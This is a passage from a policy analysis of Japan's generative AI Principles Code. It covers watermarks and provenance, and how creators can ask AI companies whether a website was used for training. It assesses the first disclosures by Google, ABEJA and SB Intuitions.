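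C2PA is a technical standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. A program that follows it attaches a record to the file of which tool made the content and how people have edited it. The program also calculates a digital fingerprint of the content and signs the record with a secret key. If someone later changes the content or the record, the fingerprint or the signature no longer matches, so anyone who checks the file can detect the change.

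A determined user can defeat either method. Anyone can remove a C2PA record by taking a screenshot, and some websites delete the record when people upload a picture. The signature shows whether someone has altered a record, but not whether someone has removed one. Watermarks are harder to remove because they are part of the content, but heavy cropping, compression or running the picture through another image generator can damage them. Paraphrasing can damage watermarks in text. The absence of a mark therefore doesn't show that a person made the work.

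One respondent wanted the drafters to delete this measure because both technologies are immature and easy to remove. Yosuke Okada also told the panel in August that watermarks were not yet technically established. They are right about the limits, but most people who share an AI picture aren't trying to hide its origin, so the marks still show where it came from.

The connection between watermarks and intellectual property is less obvious. A watermark shows that a picture came from a particular generator, but not whose drawings the generator learned from or whether the picture infringes. It can help an illustrator who finds a suspicious picture online, because it may reveal which company to ask. A company with the right detector could also use watermarks to keep AI output out of its training data.

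The broadcasters were mainly concerned about false news. They told the panel that after an earthquake in western Japan, someone posted a fake video of cracks opening in the Tottori sand dunes, and that broadcasters and the prefecture had to spend time warning the public. Against false news, a visible label would be more useful than a hidden mark that only a detector can find. The record industry asked the drafters to mention visible labels, but the nine measures don't include them.

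### Warnings and complaints

Companies should also tell users not to use output that they think infringes someone's rights. The Japanese word, *shūchi*, means making something widely known, yet the imaginary company does it with a clause in its terms of use, which few people read. A short notice beside the download button would cost no more and reach many more people. Even then, the warning only helps users who recognise the resemblance, which most would do with Doraemon but few would do with a picture by an illustrator they've never heard of.

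The last measure is a contact point for rights holders. Its stated purpose is "timely and appropriate relief", and a company may use an existing complaints system. The company should explain what a complaint needs to contain and keep records of its responses. The company has no deadline for replying, and the drafters did not specify what relief it should offer.

The broadcasters had asked for something more specific. They wanted AI businesses to promptly remove and investigate infringing output, especially on sites or platforms the businesses run themselves. The drafters did not add this. A company can easily remove a video from its own platform or add a character to a filter, but removing what the model has learned is much harder. The company may have to retrain the model without the works in question, which is extremely expensive for a large model. A creator who complains can therefore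 realistically hope for a block on similar output, but not for a model retrained without the work.

For some rights holders, just getting a reply from a company's contact point would be progress. CODA compared its dealings with American AI developers to a Little League team playing a Major League team, and feared that the developers would soon not show up for the game.

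## How creators and users can ask whether a website was used for training

A creator can complain about an output through a company's contact point. Under Principles 2 and 3, creators and users can also ask whether a particular URL is in the model's training data. The question is nearly the same under both principles, but the principles differ in who may ask and what that person may do with the answer.

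| | Principle 2 | Principle 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may ask | A rights holder in, or preparing for, a lawsuit, mediation or other legal proceedings, or their lawyer | Anyone who has generated content with the company's system or service |
| What they show | Reasons to believe they are in that position; the URL; why they are asking about it | The output and the prompt; the URL of the similar content; why they are asking about it |
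| What they pledge | To use the answer only for the purpose they state | The same, and not to use it to start a lawsuit, mediation or similar proceedings |
| What the company answers | Whether the URL is in its data, if it can easily check | The same |
| If a provider cannot answer | It names the company that developed the model | The same |

The data includes whatever the company crawled, bought, downloaded or generated for training and validation (checking the model during development). The works can be anything from films and manga to computer programs. The Japanese draft of 18 August defined a program as instructions combined to produce one result. Tamura pointed out that a program with a bug may not produce that result but may still infringe somebody's rights. The final English version does not define the term.

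The English version is unreliable on the conditions. Besides the "requesting party" mistake in both principles, it requires the "requesting generative AI businesses" to show that there is a legal dispute. In the Japanese draft, the person asking gives the reasons, which are sufficient if the company receiving them has grounds to believe them. The English version also limits Principle 3 to "an individual", but the Japanese word (者) covers companies too, so a games studio can ask about a picture it generated.

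The Principles Code does not define "preparing" for legal proceedings. A lawyer's letter would presumably be enough. One respondent in the Cabinet Office's digest of the consultation objected that creators need the information before they reach that stage, because a lawsuit takes a lot of preparation. Much depends on how companies interpret the word. An illustrator gathering evidence to decide whether to sue is preparing in the ordinary sense, and a company that required a finished complaint would defeat the purpose of the principle.

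### An illustrator finds a lookalike

Suppose an illustrator published a drawing of a fox in a bathhouse on her own website in May 2024. Two years later she finds nearly the same fox on a T-shirt. The seller tells her that he made the picture with Tanuki Draw 3.0, the imaginary image generator described earlier. If he had refused to tell her, she would have had to look for a watermark or provenance record, or write to several companies. She consults a lawyer and then writes to Tanuki Draw's developer:

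> I am preparing to sue the seller of the T-shirt in the enclosed photograph for copyright infringement, and I enclose a letter from my lawyer. My drawing has been on the web page below since 12 May 2024. Please tell me whether this page, or any other part of the same domain, was used to train Tanuki Draw 3.0. I am asking because the seller says he made the picture with your model. I will use your answer only for the lawsuit and for settlement talks with the seller.

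This meets all the conditions of Principle 2. The developer searches the list of domains that its crawler visited and the list of sources from its data provider, P. It licensed its base model from Company N and has no access to that company's records. A good answer would be:

> Yes, our crawler visited your domain between 3 and 9 March 2025, and we used data from that visit to train version 3.0. We kept no record of individual pages, so we cannot tell you whether the data included your drawing. Your domain is not on the list of sources that P gave us. We cannot check the data that Company N used to train our base model.

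The drafters expect companies to make their answers as detailed and easy to understand as possible. A bare "yes" would leave out the dates and the gap in the records, and her lawyer needs to know both. She can write to Company N next, but it may not have accepted the code.

She has pledged to use the answer only for the lawsuit and the talks, so she would break her promise if she posted it online to warn other illustrators. Because people who ask can't publish the answers, a hundred illustrators who use the same platform may each have to ask about the same domain. One respondent wanted companies to publish their training data in as much detail as possible under Principle 1, so that nobody would have to ask.

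The conditions don't require a creator to have found an output that resembles her work, although such an output makes her request easy to justify and appears in the drafters' example of a typical request. A novelist who has seen no suspicious output could be preparing to sue over the copying itself, for instance because she believes that a developer took her book from a pirate site. She can also give a specific reason for asking. One respondent wanted the drafters to state explicitly that a similar output isn't required, but they didn't.

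### A user finds a picture like their own

A café owner types "a cat in a yellow raincoat waiting for a bus, watercolour" into a postcard app and plans to put the result on a poster. An image search finds a similar cat on an illustrator's website. The owner sends the app company the picture, the prompt and the address of the illustrator's page, and explains that the answer will help them decide whether to print the poster. The owner also makes both promises in the table.

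The app company pays to use Tanuki Draw and has no training records. It replies with the developer's name, and the owner sends the developer the same material. The developer answers that the illustrator's domain is neither among the sites it crawled nor on P's list, and that it cannot check Company N's data.

This is mildly reassuring, although for one poster it would still be simpler to generate a different cat.

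The prompt shows that the person asking made the picture, but it can also be evidence of copying. If the café owner typed the title of the illustrator's drawing, the owner clearly knew about the drawing, whatever the training data contained. One respondent wanted users to prove that they had not been trying to produce a similar picture. The drafters did not add this requirement, though a company can often tell from the prompt what the user was trying to produce. They also did not explain how much a user should send if the picture took forty prompts and some retouching.

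Another respondent could not see why users should promise to keep the answer out of legal proceedings, and asked whether the promise would apply even if the answer revealed that the company had trained its model on pirated works, leaked documents or child sexual abuse material. The text gives no reason for the promise, but without it an illustrator could generate an image resembling her work, ask about it as a user and then sue, without meeting the conditions of Principle 2.

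The drafters narrowed the promise. In the consultation draft, as this respondent quoted it, it extended to "other legal proceedings". In the August draft, users promise only not to use the answer to *file* a lawsuit or apply for mediation or another out-of-court procedure. The final English version obscures this limit by ruling out use "for litigation". If the illustrator sues the café owner, the Japanese wording allows the owner to use the developer's "no" in defence, provided that the owner named this purpose when asking, whereas the English wording rules this out.

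### An address, not a work

The company says whether a web address was a source of its training data. It does not have to find out whether the data contains a particular work.

The Secretariat added a footnote to each principle in August to make this clear. According to the Japanese draft, Principle 2 is not meant for asking whether the creator's work was among the crawled material. Okumura found the footnotes hard to follow. In the Cabinet Office's minutes of 18 August, Okumura asked whether they meant that people can ask if the data includes the URL, but not if it contains something similar to a given work, and the Secretariat confirmed this. Okumura suggested that the footnotes state what people can ask as well as what they can't.

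The final English footnotes partly achieve this. They exclude questions about the work "beyond the scope of" the reference information, the drafters' term for the URL the person supplies. However, the first footnote refers to "typical terms of service examples", which makes no sense here. The Japanese draft refers instead to the typical examples in the code's own detailed provisions.

In those examples, the person gives the address of a page and asks about its domain, the part of the address that every page on the site shares. A company can therefore follow the code by answering for the whole site. If its records show individual pages, its answer should include them, since the drafters want answers as detailed as possible.

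The limit makes requests much easier to answer. A list of a million domains fits in a small file, and a program can search it almost instantly. To look for a drawing, the company would have to compute the drawing's fingerprint and compare it with the fingerprint of every picture in its data, allowing for cropped and resized copies. A company that deleted the pictures after training could not do this.

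CODA had asked for the opposite in its submission to the panel. It argued that a URL should identify a work, as a catalogue number does, and not just the location of a source. Companies would then check in good faith whether their data included, for example, videos containing that work. An animation studio's official site may have only a trailer, while whole episodes are on sites the studio does not know about. A company could truthfully say it had not used the official site even if it had trained on the episodes.

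The studio can partly get around the limit by sending the addresses of any illegal uploads it has found, since Principle 2 doesn't require the URL to belong to the person asking. This works for a small pirate site, but if the uploads are on a major video platform, the studio learns almost nothing from an answer about the domain.

A company also has to answer only if it can "easily access and verify" the information. IFPI asked the drafters to delete this condition, according to the Cabinet Office's minutes of 23 April. Some limit is reasonable, but the drafters did not say how much effort a company must make, and a company can reduce the number of questions it has to answer by keeping fewer records. The measure on training logs in Principle 1 encourages record-keeping, but only weakly.

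### What a "yes" or a "no" proves

Under the Agency for Cultural Affairs' guidance, a court would normally presume reliance if the model was trained on the work, even if the user had never seen it. The presumption may fail if the developer has technical safeguards that keep the model from reproducing the creative expression in its training data. A user who knew the work has relied on it, whatever the training data contained. If the user did not know the work and the model was not trained on it, any similarity is coincidental and there is no infringement.

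The T-shirt seller says he had never seen the fox, so the illustrator needs the presumption. The developer's "yes" helps her, but it does not establish that the model was trained on her drawing, because the answer is about her site as a whole.

How much a "yes" helps a creator depends on the site. If a developer crawled a platform with 20 million pictures, copied 2 million at random and kept 1 million after cleaning the data, a "yes" by itself means a 1 in 20 chance that the model was trained on the work of someone with a single drawing there. If the developer copied all 60 drawings on an illustrator's own site and kept half, the chance for each drawing is 1 in 2. Both chances are considerably higher if the model's output closely resembles the drawing, since a close likeness is much more probable if the model was trained on the drawing than if it was not.

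A "no" means only that the address is not in the records the company searched. The drawing may still have reached the developer through a repost on another site, a supplier that provided no addresses, or the base model. A "no" is most convincing when the developer trained the whole model itself, logged every source and lists the records it checked.

Industry and rights holders disagree about how much this procedure is needed. JEITA, the electronics industry association, told the panel in April that there was less reason for a separate way of asking because, under the Agency's guidance, a high degree of similarity can itself support a presumption of reliance. CODA argued that even when an output closely resembles an existing work, it is extremely difficult for the rights holder to prove training or reliance. JEITA is right about a near-exact copy of a complicated drawing, which nobody would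 attribute to coincidence. An answer about whether a website was used for training is more useful when the similarity might be strong enough to infringe but could still be a coincidence, as with two drawings of cats in yellow raincoats.

The illustrator also has to prove that the T-shirt is similar to her work, and an answer about training data cannot prove that. If the T-shirt shares only her idea of a fox in a bathhouse, her claim fails even if the developer admits that it trained on every drawing on her site.

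### Fees, limits and response times

To prevent abuse, a company may charge a fee or limit the number of requests in a given period. The drafters warn against fees and limits that would discourage people from asking or make them give up, but give no amounts. A fee of 50,000 yen would put off nearly every café owner, though 500 yen would hardly deter anyone preparing a lawsuit. A limit of one request a month would seriously hinder a publisher with hundreds of authors but not an illustrator with one website.

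Many respondents saw this as a weak point. Some wanted a maximum fee with reductions for individual creators, and others wanted the government to draw up a standard for the whole industry. IFPI wanted no fees or limits on volume. The final text includes none of these proposals.

The Code sets no deadline for answering, although one respondent asked for one. Companies should answer promptly and within a reasonable period, and under Principle 2 they should try not to hinder the person's legal claim. A two-month delay would rarely ruin a claim for damages, since the victim normally has three years from learning of the damage and who caused it. The same delay would be much worse for someone who wants a court to stop the T-shirts before the summer.

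The drafters encourage each company to publish a policy on requests that takes account of technical difficulty, cost and the purpose of the request. A useful policy would state the fee, the limit, the usual response time and which records the company searches. There is no official request form, although respondents had asked for one that individuals could fill in themselves. One respondent warned that companies that find it hard to set up a contact point tend to neglect it.

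### Getting the same information through the courts

The Principles Code mentions two alternatives: party inquiries and document production orders, both under the Code of Civil Procedure. Respondents who thought these made Principle 2 unnecessary pointed to two more that are available before a lawsuit begins.

| Route | When | Who can receive it | If they refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principle 2 | Before or during proceedings | An AI business that has accepted the code | No legal penalty; the company should explain |
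| Pre-suit inquiry | After written notice of a planned lawsuit | The future defendant | No penalty |
| Bar association inquiry | Once a lawyer has taken the case | Any organisation | No penalty |
| Party inquiry | During a lawsuit | The other party | No penalty |
| Document production order | During a lawsuit | Anyone who holds the document | The court may accept the other side's account of the document, or fine a holder who is not a party |

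The illustrator is suing the seller, not the developer, so she cannot send the developer a party inquiry. Her lawyer can ask the bar association to write to the developer, but the developer faces no penalty for ignoring the letter. She can also ask the court to order the developer to produce its crawling records. She has to identify the documents and explain what they would prove, and the developer can object that they contain technical secrets. If the court grants the order, she may see far more than she would under the Principles Code, including records of individual pages.

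Principle 2 is therefore much weaker than a court order, but it can be quicker and cheaper. She can also use it before paying for a lawsuit, when an answer can still persuade her not to sue. The pre-suit inquiry is the closest equivalent, but she can use it only against the person she plans to sue.

### Who should judge a request?

ABEJA, speaking for the 11 start-ups, told the panel in April that Principle 2 requires more than the existing rules of evidence do. It asked why copyright owners with a grievance about AI should get this privilege when people whose life or health is at stake do not. It also pointed out that rights holders around the world were already suing AI companies without Principle 2.

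The publishers had given the panel a different account, saying that many rights holders give up because a lawsuit is too great a burden for one person. A lack of lawsuits, they said, therefore doesn't show that nobody has a complaint. Both accounts can be true. The best-known Japanese plaintiffs so far are newspaper groups, which can afford to start a case before they know what the evidence will show, while an illustrator usually can't.

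ABEJA's practical objection was that it would be unfair to make a start-up, which may have no legally trained staff, decide whether the person asking really owns the copyright and needs the evidence. Judges and bar associations already make such decisions. The worry is reasonable because a court hears both sides before ordering disclosure, while the start-up only has the word of the person asking. But ABEJA overstated the work involved. The start-up needs grounds to believe that the person is in, or preparing for, legal proceedings over their rights, and a lawyer's letter can provide them. It doesn't have to rule on who owns the copyright or whether the person already has enough evidence.

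The Business Software Alliance wanted the drafters to delete both principles. In its January comments, it argued that companies that obey the law naturally expect not to face further requirements, and that "comply or explain" could create legal uncertainty for them. The final code partly addresses this concern by stating that it is not legally binding.

The number of possible requests is more of a problem under Principle 3, because few people are preparing a lawsuit at any given time but a popular chatbot has millions of users. Some respondents feared they would receive many frivolous requests. JEITA questioned why the company should pay for checking when the user benefits from the output. Charging the user a modest fee would be a fair response. A company could also build a web page where people type in a domain and get an automatic answer, although competitors could then use it to learn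 which websites the company used.

One respondent was concerned about people who publish models without running a service. Because providers can pass on the developer's name, questions from dozens of apps may end up with one small developer. The respondent wanted the provider to be mainly responsible for answering. That would reduce the burden on the developer, but the illustrator would have to rely on a company that knows nothing about the data.

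Rights holders complained, by contrast, that companies could too easily avoid answering. The Recording Industry Association of Japan feared that each company would decide for itself what counts as a trade secret and that no outsider could check the decision. It also wanted people to be allowed to ask about matters not on the list if they had a legitimate reason, such as obtaining a legal remedy.

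The most promising proposal in the digest came from a respondent who wanted a third party to confirm, outside court, whether a performer's work was in the training data. The performer would get a simple yes or no. An independent body could examine a company's records in confidence, which would ease the record industry's worry about secrecy, and start-ups would not have to judge requests themselves. The body would need funding and access to the records, and the drafters did not adopt the idea.

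### Answering someone who may sue you

Atsushi Okada doubts that companies will volunteer information to someone about to sue them. This is the most basic objection to Principle 2, and a respondent to the consultation had already raised it, arguing that a company has no incentive to hand over information that could be used against it.

The drafters partly concede this in a note to Principle 2, where they invite companies to consider their litigation strategy when deciding how to respond to a current or future opponent in legal proceedings. The Japanese draft had no such note under Principle 3. On 18 August, Okumura asked whether it was missing because users ask about their own output and promise not to start proceedings, and the Secretariat said it was. The final English version still has the note under both principles, perhaps as a side effect of the Secretariat's promise at the same meeting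 to make the two passages match.

According to the Cabinet Office's minutes, the Secretariat gave Okada two reasons for hope: the AI business will not always be the defendant, and companies in some foreign lawsuits have disclosed information without the other side having to use discovery, the procedure for demanding evidence from an opponent. The Secretariat described the two principles as a way for the parties to deal with each other constructively outside court.

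The first reason is only partly convincing. The developer might be glad to help settle the illustrator's lawsuit against the T-shirt seller, but a "yes" could also persuade her to sue the developer. The foreign examples are less encouraging than they sound, because those companies were already in court. A company that expects a judge to order disclosure may prefer to offer it first, but under the code it has no reason to expect such an order.

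A company that did not use a website for training has a good reason to say so, because an early "no" can end a dispute before it becomes expensive. But if a company answered only when the answer was "no", people would soon treat its refusals as a "yes". It can avoid this by answering everyone or no one. Akinai reports that two of the first five companies to file, Google and ABEJA, have said they will not answer rights holders' questions about individual URLs.

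## What the first companies to sign up disclosed

Besides Google and ABEJA, three businesses filed on the opening day, 26 October 2026: SB Intuitions, Truth-Science and By My Side Labs. Akinai took the names from the Secretariat's public list as of 27 October.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta were not on that list. Neither were NTT, NEC and Fujitsu, which have their own language models and are much bigger than any of the Japanese companies that filed. This doesn't show that any of them refused. The Secretariat had warned that a filing could take some time to appear, so the list may have grown since.

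ABEJA's presence is a little surprising, because it had been one of the draft's sharpest critics. In April it presented a statement to the expert panel on behalf of 11 start-ups, including Stockmark, AIdeaLab and Laboro.AI. Of the 11, only ABEJA was on the list of 27 October. It had already made a voluntary disclosure in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), where it answered an international questionnaire about how it manages the risks of AI.

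The list names Google LLC, the American company. According to the official summary of the panel's November 2025 meeting, one member worried that the largest platforms might appear to follow a voluntary guideline while offering only explanations. Whether that concern applies to Google depends on the quality of its explanations.

Truth-Science and By My Side Labs are the least known of the five. The list gives no legal form for either, so they may be individuals or very small businesses. Akinai does not describe what they disclosed, but gives some details for the other three:

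| | Google | ABEJA | SB Intuitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | The foundation models and generative AI services it offers to the public in Japan | Not reported | The Sarashina3 series and others |
| Training data | Covers the items in Principle 1; details not reported | Part of its training datasets is public | Not reported |
| Crawlers | Publishes a list; websites can refuse training through Google-Extended | Does not hold the URLs it crawled | Not reported |
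| Questions under Principles 2 and 3 | Declines to answer | Declines to answer | Answers within the range it judges reasonable |
| What a person with a question can do | Nothing under these principles | Search the public datasets | Fill in a web form; a published policy gives the scope and usual timing of answers |

### Google-Extended

Google-Extended is a setting that lets a website's operator decide whether Google may train its AI on the site's content. The operator refuses by adding two lines to robots.txt:

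```
User-agent: Google-Extended
Disallow: /
```

This rule is written like one for a crawler, but no crawler has that name. Googlebot and Google's other crawlers still visit the site and copy its pages, and the rule governs what Google may do with the copies. A newspaper can therefore refuse training without disappearing from Google's search results, the problem Tamura had wanted the code to address.

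The drawback is that an illustrator who finds Googlebot in her server log can tell that Google copied her page, but not whether it did so for its search engine, its AI or both.

In December 2025, Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models, which scores AI companies on transparency, gave Google a point for naming its crawlers and explaining how to opt out. According to the center's *Google Transparency Report*, the opt-out setting controls whether Google may use content it crawls from a site to train future generations of Gemini, its main family of models, so opting out does not affect models already in use.

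Google said its list shows common crawlers that are likely to appear in log files and that people have asked about. The list may therefore be incomplete, and Principle 1 has no exception for uncommon crawlers. Both the list and the setting were public ten months before Google filed, so the filing gave website operators little information about crawlers that they could not already have found, although it did put that information one click away from a government list.

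### Why Google will not answer questions about URLs

Google wrote that a system of disclosure by URL does not reflect "current technical reality". Akinai reports three reasons:

- A foundation model is not a database that keeps its training data, and the original data and URLs are not inside it.
- No mechanism currently exists that can reliably tell outsiders whether Google used a particular URL for training.
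- Publishing this information could reveal trade secrets or information about safety.

The point about databases is true of models, but creators would be asking about Google's data, and Google could search its crawling records without using a model.

Google-Extended makes this reason look even weaker. To keep a website's pages out of Gemini, Google has to know at some point before training which pages came from that website. Google may lose track of this later, because developers remove duplicates, cut documents into pieces and mix them with data from other sources. But then the honest explanation would be that Google no longer has the records, and that is not among the reasons Akinai reports.

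The lack of a reliable mechanism is a better reason, but it's harder to classify. If Google means that nobody could build one, it is claiming technical impossibility and should give grounds. The statement that models do not contain URLs isn't enough, for the reason above. If Google means that it has not built one yet, it should say when it expects to. Akinai notes that Google gives no date.

Google also sets itself a higher standard than the drafters did. The drafters would accept an answer about a whole domain, based on records that are easy to check. Such an answer doesn't have to be certain. Even an incomplete answer would be more useful to a creator than none, such as "our crawler copied pages from your domain in 2025, but we can't tell which of them we kept."

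However, Google could also rely on a separate passage in the code on choosing to explain. It allows a company to decline all or part of a principle for reasons such as its being "inconsistent with technological realities" (Cabinet Office translation), and Google's wording is very close to this. The passage does not mention impossibility or a completion date, but it calls for the company to make sufficient efforts to win the understanding of rights holders and users.

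On this reading, the drafters allowed for what Google did, and the remaining question is whether its reasons would satisfy a reasonable illustrator. They probably would not, because she still doesn't know whether Google keeps a record of the domains in its training data. Google could explain in a sentence or two whether such a record exists, for which models, and why searching it would give misleading answers.

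The trade secrets argument is the safest of the three because the code expressly protects trade secrets. But Google refuses to answer any request from anyone, whereas the imaginary company in the Secretariat's sample explanation withholds only one supplier's name. A company that refuses everyone in advance skips the sincere consideration and consultation that the drafters expected. Google could reply that this expectation is part of the principles it has declined.

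Creators cannot tell from these reasons whether Google is unable to find the answers or is withholding them. Both can be true of different records, for example if Google has good records for recent models and poor ones for old models, but Google would have to say so.

### The case for Google

Google has better arguments than the ones about what is inside a model.

One is the volume of requests. CCIA, a trade group to which Google belongs, told the government in January that it supports transparency about training data as long as the measures are technically feasible and proportionate. According to CCIA's summary of its comments, it also said that answering individual requests at scale would be a substantial burden. Google has far more users than the other companies on the list, and any of those users could ask a question under Principle 3.

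The burden is easy to exaggerate, though. Suppose 10 million people in Japan use a company's AI and one in 10,000 of them asks about a URL each year. The company would receive 1,000 requests a year, or about four per working day. That would be a serious nuisance for a start-up but not for Google, which could also charge a fee or limit the number of requests.

The risk of inaccurate answers is a stronger argument, because an answer under Principle 2 becomes part of a legal dispute. If Google says "no" and the drawing turns out to have come from a repost or a purchased dataset, the illustrator may already have dropped a good claim, and Google will have to explain a false statement to a judge. If Google says "yes" about a domain but had deleted the relevant page before training, a court may presume reliance that never happened. A company with many models, each with several versions and different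 data, has more chances to make such mistakes than a company with one. Careful wording would reduce this risk, but people tend to forget the qualifications attached to a "no".

A "yes" from Google might also be less informative than one from a small developer. Google's crawlers visit so much of the public web that the answer could be "yes" for most websites that have not refused. The illustrator could have guessed that answer, but she would still prefer to have it in writing because a guess would be of little use in court.

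The safety argument also has some merit, because someone who knows that a developer trains on a certain website can plant text there to influence the next model. But a person who asks under Principle 2 or 3 has to identify a URL and explain why they are asking, so the company could turn down a request that looked like preparation for an attack. An attacker also doesn't need a confirmed source, since planting text on a few popular websites takes little effort.

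Google filed under its own name on the first day and said openly that it would not answer. That is the best thing to say for it, because creators can now criticise its specific reasons, which they can't do with a company that has published nothing.

An illustrator can find out only a limited amount about whether Google used a drawing she posted on her site. She can search for the page on Google, and if it comes up, Google's crawler has been there. She can also check her site's robots.txt. If it already blocked Google-Extended when she posted the drawing, Google says it does not train Gemini on the copy it crawled from her site. Otherwise, Google may have used the drawing, and she can't find out from the filing whether it did.

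### ABEJA does not have the URLs

ABEJA said it will not respond to requests because it does not hold the URLs that were crawled for its training datasets. It added that part of those datasets is public and asked people to look for themselves.

This explanation is better than Google's in one respect, because it concerns the records rather than the model, and a company can't easily access a list if none exists. It also fits what ABEJA told the panel in April about crawlers that don't log each article.

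However, the same account raises a doubt, because if ABEJA kept the list of home pages where its crawler started, it could answer many questions about domains without any article's URL. It may have no such list, since in April it was describing the industry and not necessarily its own crawling. Its reason, as Akinai quotes it, covers only the crawled URLs.

It is also unclear why ABEJA does not hold the addresses. A crawler normally keeps a record of the addresses it has visited so that it doesn't download the same page twice, so they exist for a while. Perhaps ABEJA deleted them when the crawl ended, or perhaps another organisation did the crawling and passed on only the text. Either would be a good reason for saying that an answer is impossible, and ABEJA could state it in one line. If another organisation did the crawling, its name would be the most useful thing ABEJA could disclose to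 a creator, because that organisation might still have the addresses.

The reason also applies only to data that ABEJA has already collected. If ABEJA still gives the same reason for models it trains in 2028, readers can reasonably think that it chose not to keep the addresses.

A novelist who suspects ABEJA of using her book can download the public datasets, or ask a friend who programs to do it, and search for a few distinctive sentences from the book. This can show that the book itself is in the data, which an answer about a domain cannot. She has also made no promise about how she will use the results, so she can publish them or use them in a lawsuit.

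But she can search only the public datasets, so even if she finds nothing, the book may be in the data that isn't public. ABEJA is also asking her to do work that Principle 2 assigns to the company. If the public datasets list a source for each document, ABEJA could search them as easily as she can, and could have offered to tell her whether the book is in them.

### SB Intuitions will answer, within reason

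SB Intuitions is the only one of the three that agreed to answer questions. It is a subsidiary of the telecommunications company SoftBank and develops Sarashina, a series of models specialising in Japanese. SB Intuitions (2026) describes the Sarashina3 series as its latest release. It also says it is extending its research to images and other media, and to models for fields such as medicine, finance and advertising.

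A rights holder can ask whether a URL is in the training or validation data, or among the sources the company collected that data from. A user can ask the same about the URL of content that resembles their output. Because the question also covers sources, the company can answer about a domain even if it has no record of the page. Rights holders and users both submit their requests through the company's enquiry form.

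The promise is limited by which records SB Intuitions has kept and how it manages them. The company also answers only "within the range it judges reasonable", which would allow it to refuse anyone.

Yet the drafters used much the same standard, since they hoped each company would publish a policy on requests based on "reasonable judgment". Even a company acting in good faith would want some room to refuse a request for 50,000 URLs. SB Intuitions has published such a policy, which also indicates how long people will wait, although the code sets no deadline.

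*Building a Crawling Platform for an Original Japanese Web Corpus* (2026), by Ishihara of SB Intuitions, explains why the company built its own crawler rather than relying on Common Crawl alone. Only about 5 per cent of Common Crawl is in Japanese. The archive also takes a limited number of pages from each domain, so it probably misses much of what is on the most useful Japanese sites.

A developer that runs its own crawler can decide what to record. SB Intuitions may not have saved the addresses, but if it didn't, it can't hold a supplier responsible.

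Deeper crawling also makes a "yes" stronger evidence that a developer used a particular work. Suppose a novelist has posted 200 short stories on her website. If a crawler copied only 20 pages, chosen at random, a "yes" for her domain leaves a 10 per cent chance that it copied any particular story. If it copied the whole site, the only remaining doubt is whether the company deleted some stories before training. A "yes" from SB Intuitions about data from its own crawler could therefore be stronger evidence than a "yes" from a developer that used only Common Crawl. The novelist should ask whether the data came from the developer's own crawler or from Common Crawl.

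Sarashina's developer made the most helpful of the three disclosures, but most creators are less likely to need it than the other two and may get little use from the answer. Far fewer people use Sarashina than Gemini, so a creator is much less likely to come across a lookalike made with it. An illustrator has even less reason to ask about a model that writes text.

SB Intuitions' promise will be easier to judge once people have used the form. If the company replies by naming the records it searched and saying what is missing, it would be doing what the drafters hoped for. If it rejected nearly every request as unreasonable, it would in practice not be following the two principles, and would owe creators an explanation of the kind Google and ABEJA have already tried to give.

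## What pressure there is to comply, and whether it is enough

A company that ignores the code breaks no law and pays no fine, and it does not have to explain why it has not signed up. If it does sign up, the Secretariat will not review what it publishes.

The incentives can discourage filing, because a filing gives critics something to criticise, while a company that doesn't file is only missing from a list. One respondent in the Cabinet Office's digest of the consultation wanted concrete measures so that companies that comply would not feel unfairly treated compared with those that only explain or do neither. The final text has no such measures.

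Any pressure therefore has to come from outside the code, from customers, government buyers, officials or the prospect of a stricter law. This pressure is probably enough to persuade Japanese companies that depend on good relations with officials and corporate customers to comply. There is little sign so far that it can make a large foreign company answer an illustrator's question.

### The public list

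Watanabe tells companies that they cannot ignore the code, even though it isn't binding, because the public list lets markets and business partners see how each company has responded. The drafters similarly expected companies' varied responses to build up over time, so that the market could give proper credit to those that do well. Okumura read out the passage saying this on 18 August, according to the Cabinet Office's minutes.

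The list would put more pressure on companies if it showed who was missing, but there is no official register of companies in scope to compare it with. A journalist who wants to report that a company is missing from the list must first work out whether the code covers that company. This is easy for the company behind a famous chatbot but much harder for one that sells a tool to a single industry.

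Few of the best-known developers filed on the opening day, which gives little support to the respondents who thought the list would amount to compulsion. But one day is weak evidence, and a company with many products may need longer to prepare.

Another respondent wanted the Secretariat or a similar body to review how companies had responded to Principle 1 and publish the results, so that those that followed it would be protected from criticism. Creators wanted checks to catch false statements. A review could have served both purposes, but the Secretariat would have needed staff who could judge technical explanations, and publishing that a company had failed would have been close to a sanction.

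### Customers

One respondent hoped companies would use the disclosures as a standard when checking potential AI suppliers. Another supported Principle 1 because reasonable disclosure could earn trust and win customers.

A games studio that wants to buy an image generator could ask each supplier whether it has accepted the code, how it avoids pirate sites and whether it answers questions about URLs. It has good reason to ask, because it may have to withdraw a game if a picture in it infringes copyright. A supplier with SB Intuitions' policy on answering questions would do better than one with Google's.

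But the studio also cares about picture quality and price, and it has other ways to protect itself. Several large suppliers, including Google and Microsoft, promise to cover certain copyright claims against their business customers. A studio with such a promise has less need to know what is in the training data.

Customers and creators also want different things from Principle 2. If an illustrator sues the studio, a "yes" from the supplier helps her show reliance, and the studio may lose its best defence. A cautious customer might prefer a supplier that answers its own users under Principle 3 and tells rights holders nothing. Customer pressure could therefore improve disclosure under Principles 1 and 3 but make companies less willing to follow Principle 2.

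One respondent suggested that managers have a further incentive to comply, because treating the Principle 1 disclosure as an account of internal controls may give the company and its directors a better chance of avoiding liability when something goes wrong. This is plausible if the company does what it has published, but if it doesn't, the disclosure would be useful evidence for anyone suing it.

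### Government contracts

The government could put much more pressure on companies through its own purchasing. Ministries already have to follow the *Guideline on the Procurement and Use of Generative AI* (2026), which covers planning, buying, developing and using generative AI systems. The current version dates from 12 June, before the government adopted the code. The Digital Agency is considering revising it, and Akinai reports that one question is whether to add the contents of other guidelines, including the code.

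The effect would depend on what the guideline required. If bidders only had to accept the code, Google would already qualify, although it declines two of the three principles. If they had to answer questions about URLs, some would have to change what they do, but the government would then be penalising companies for using an option the code gives them. Ministries could instead award points for good explanations, but somebody would have to judge them, and the Secretariat has declined to do so.

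A tender rule would also have to account for the code's exclusions. A supplier that adapts a general-purpose model for one ministry, using only that ministry's data, may fall outside the code and so have nothing to file.

Such a rule could hurt small companies most. One respondent predicted that many of them could not afford to comply and would then lose out when the government chose companies for its projects. The respondent argued that this would undermine the government's efforts to promote start-ups, and so opposed giving companies certain incentives to comply. On 18 August, Yosuke Okada likewise asked the government to make sure that the conditions for public tenders did not turn the code into an excessive burden.

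### Stock-exchange listing

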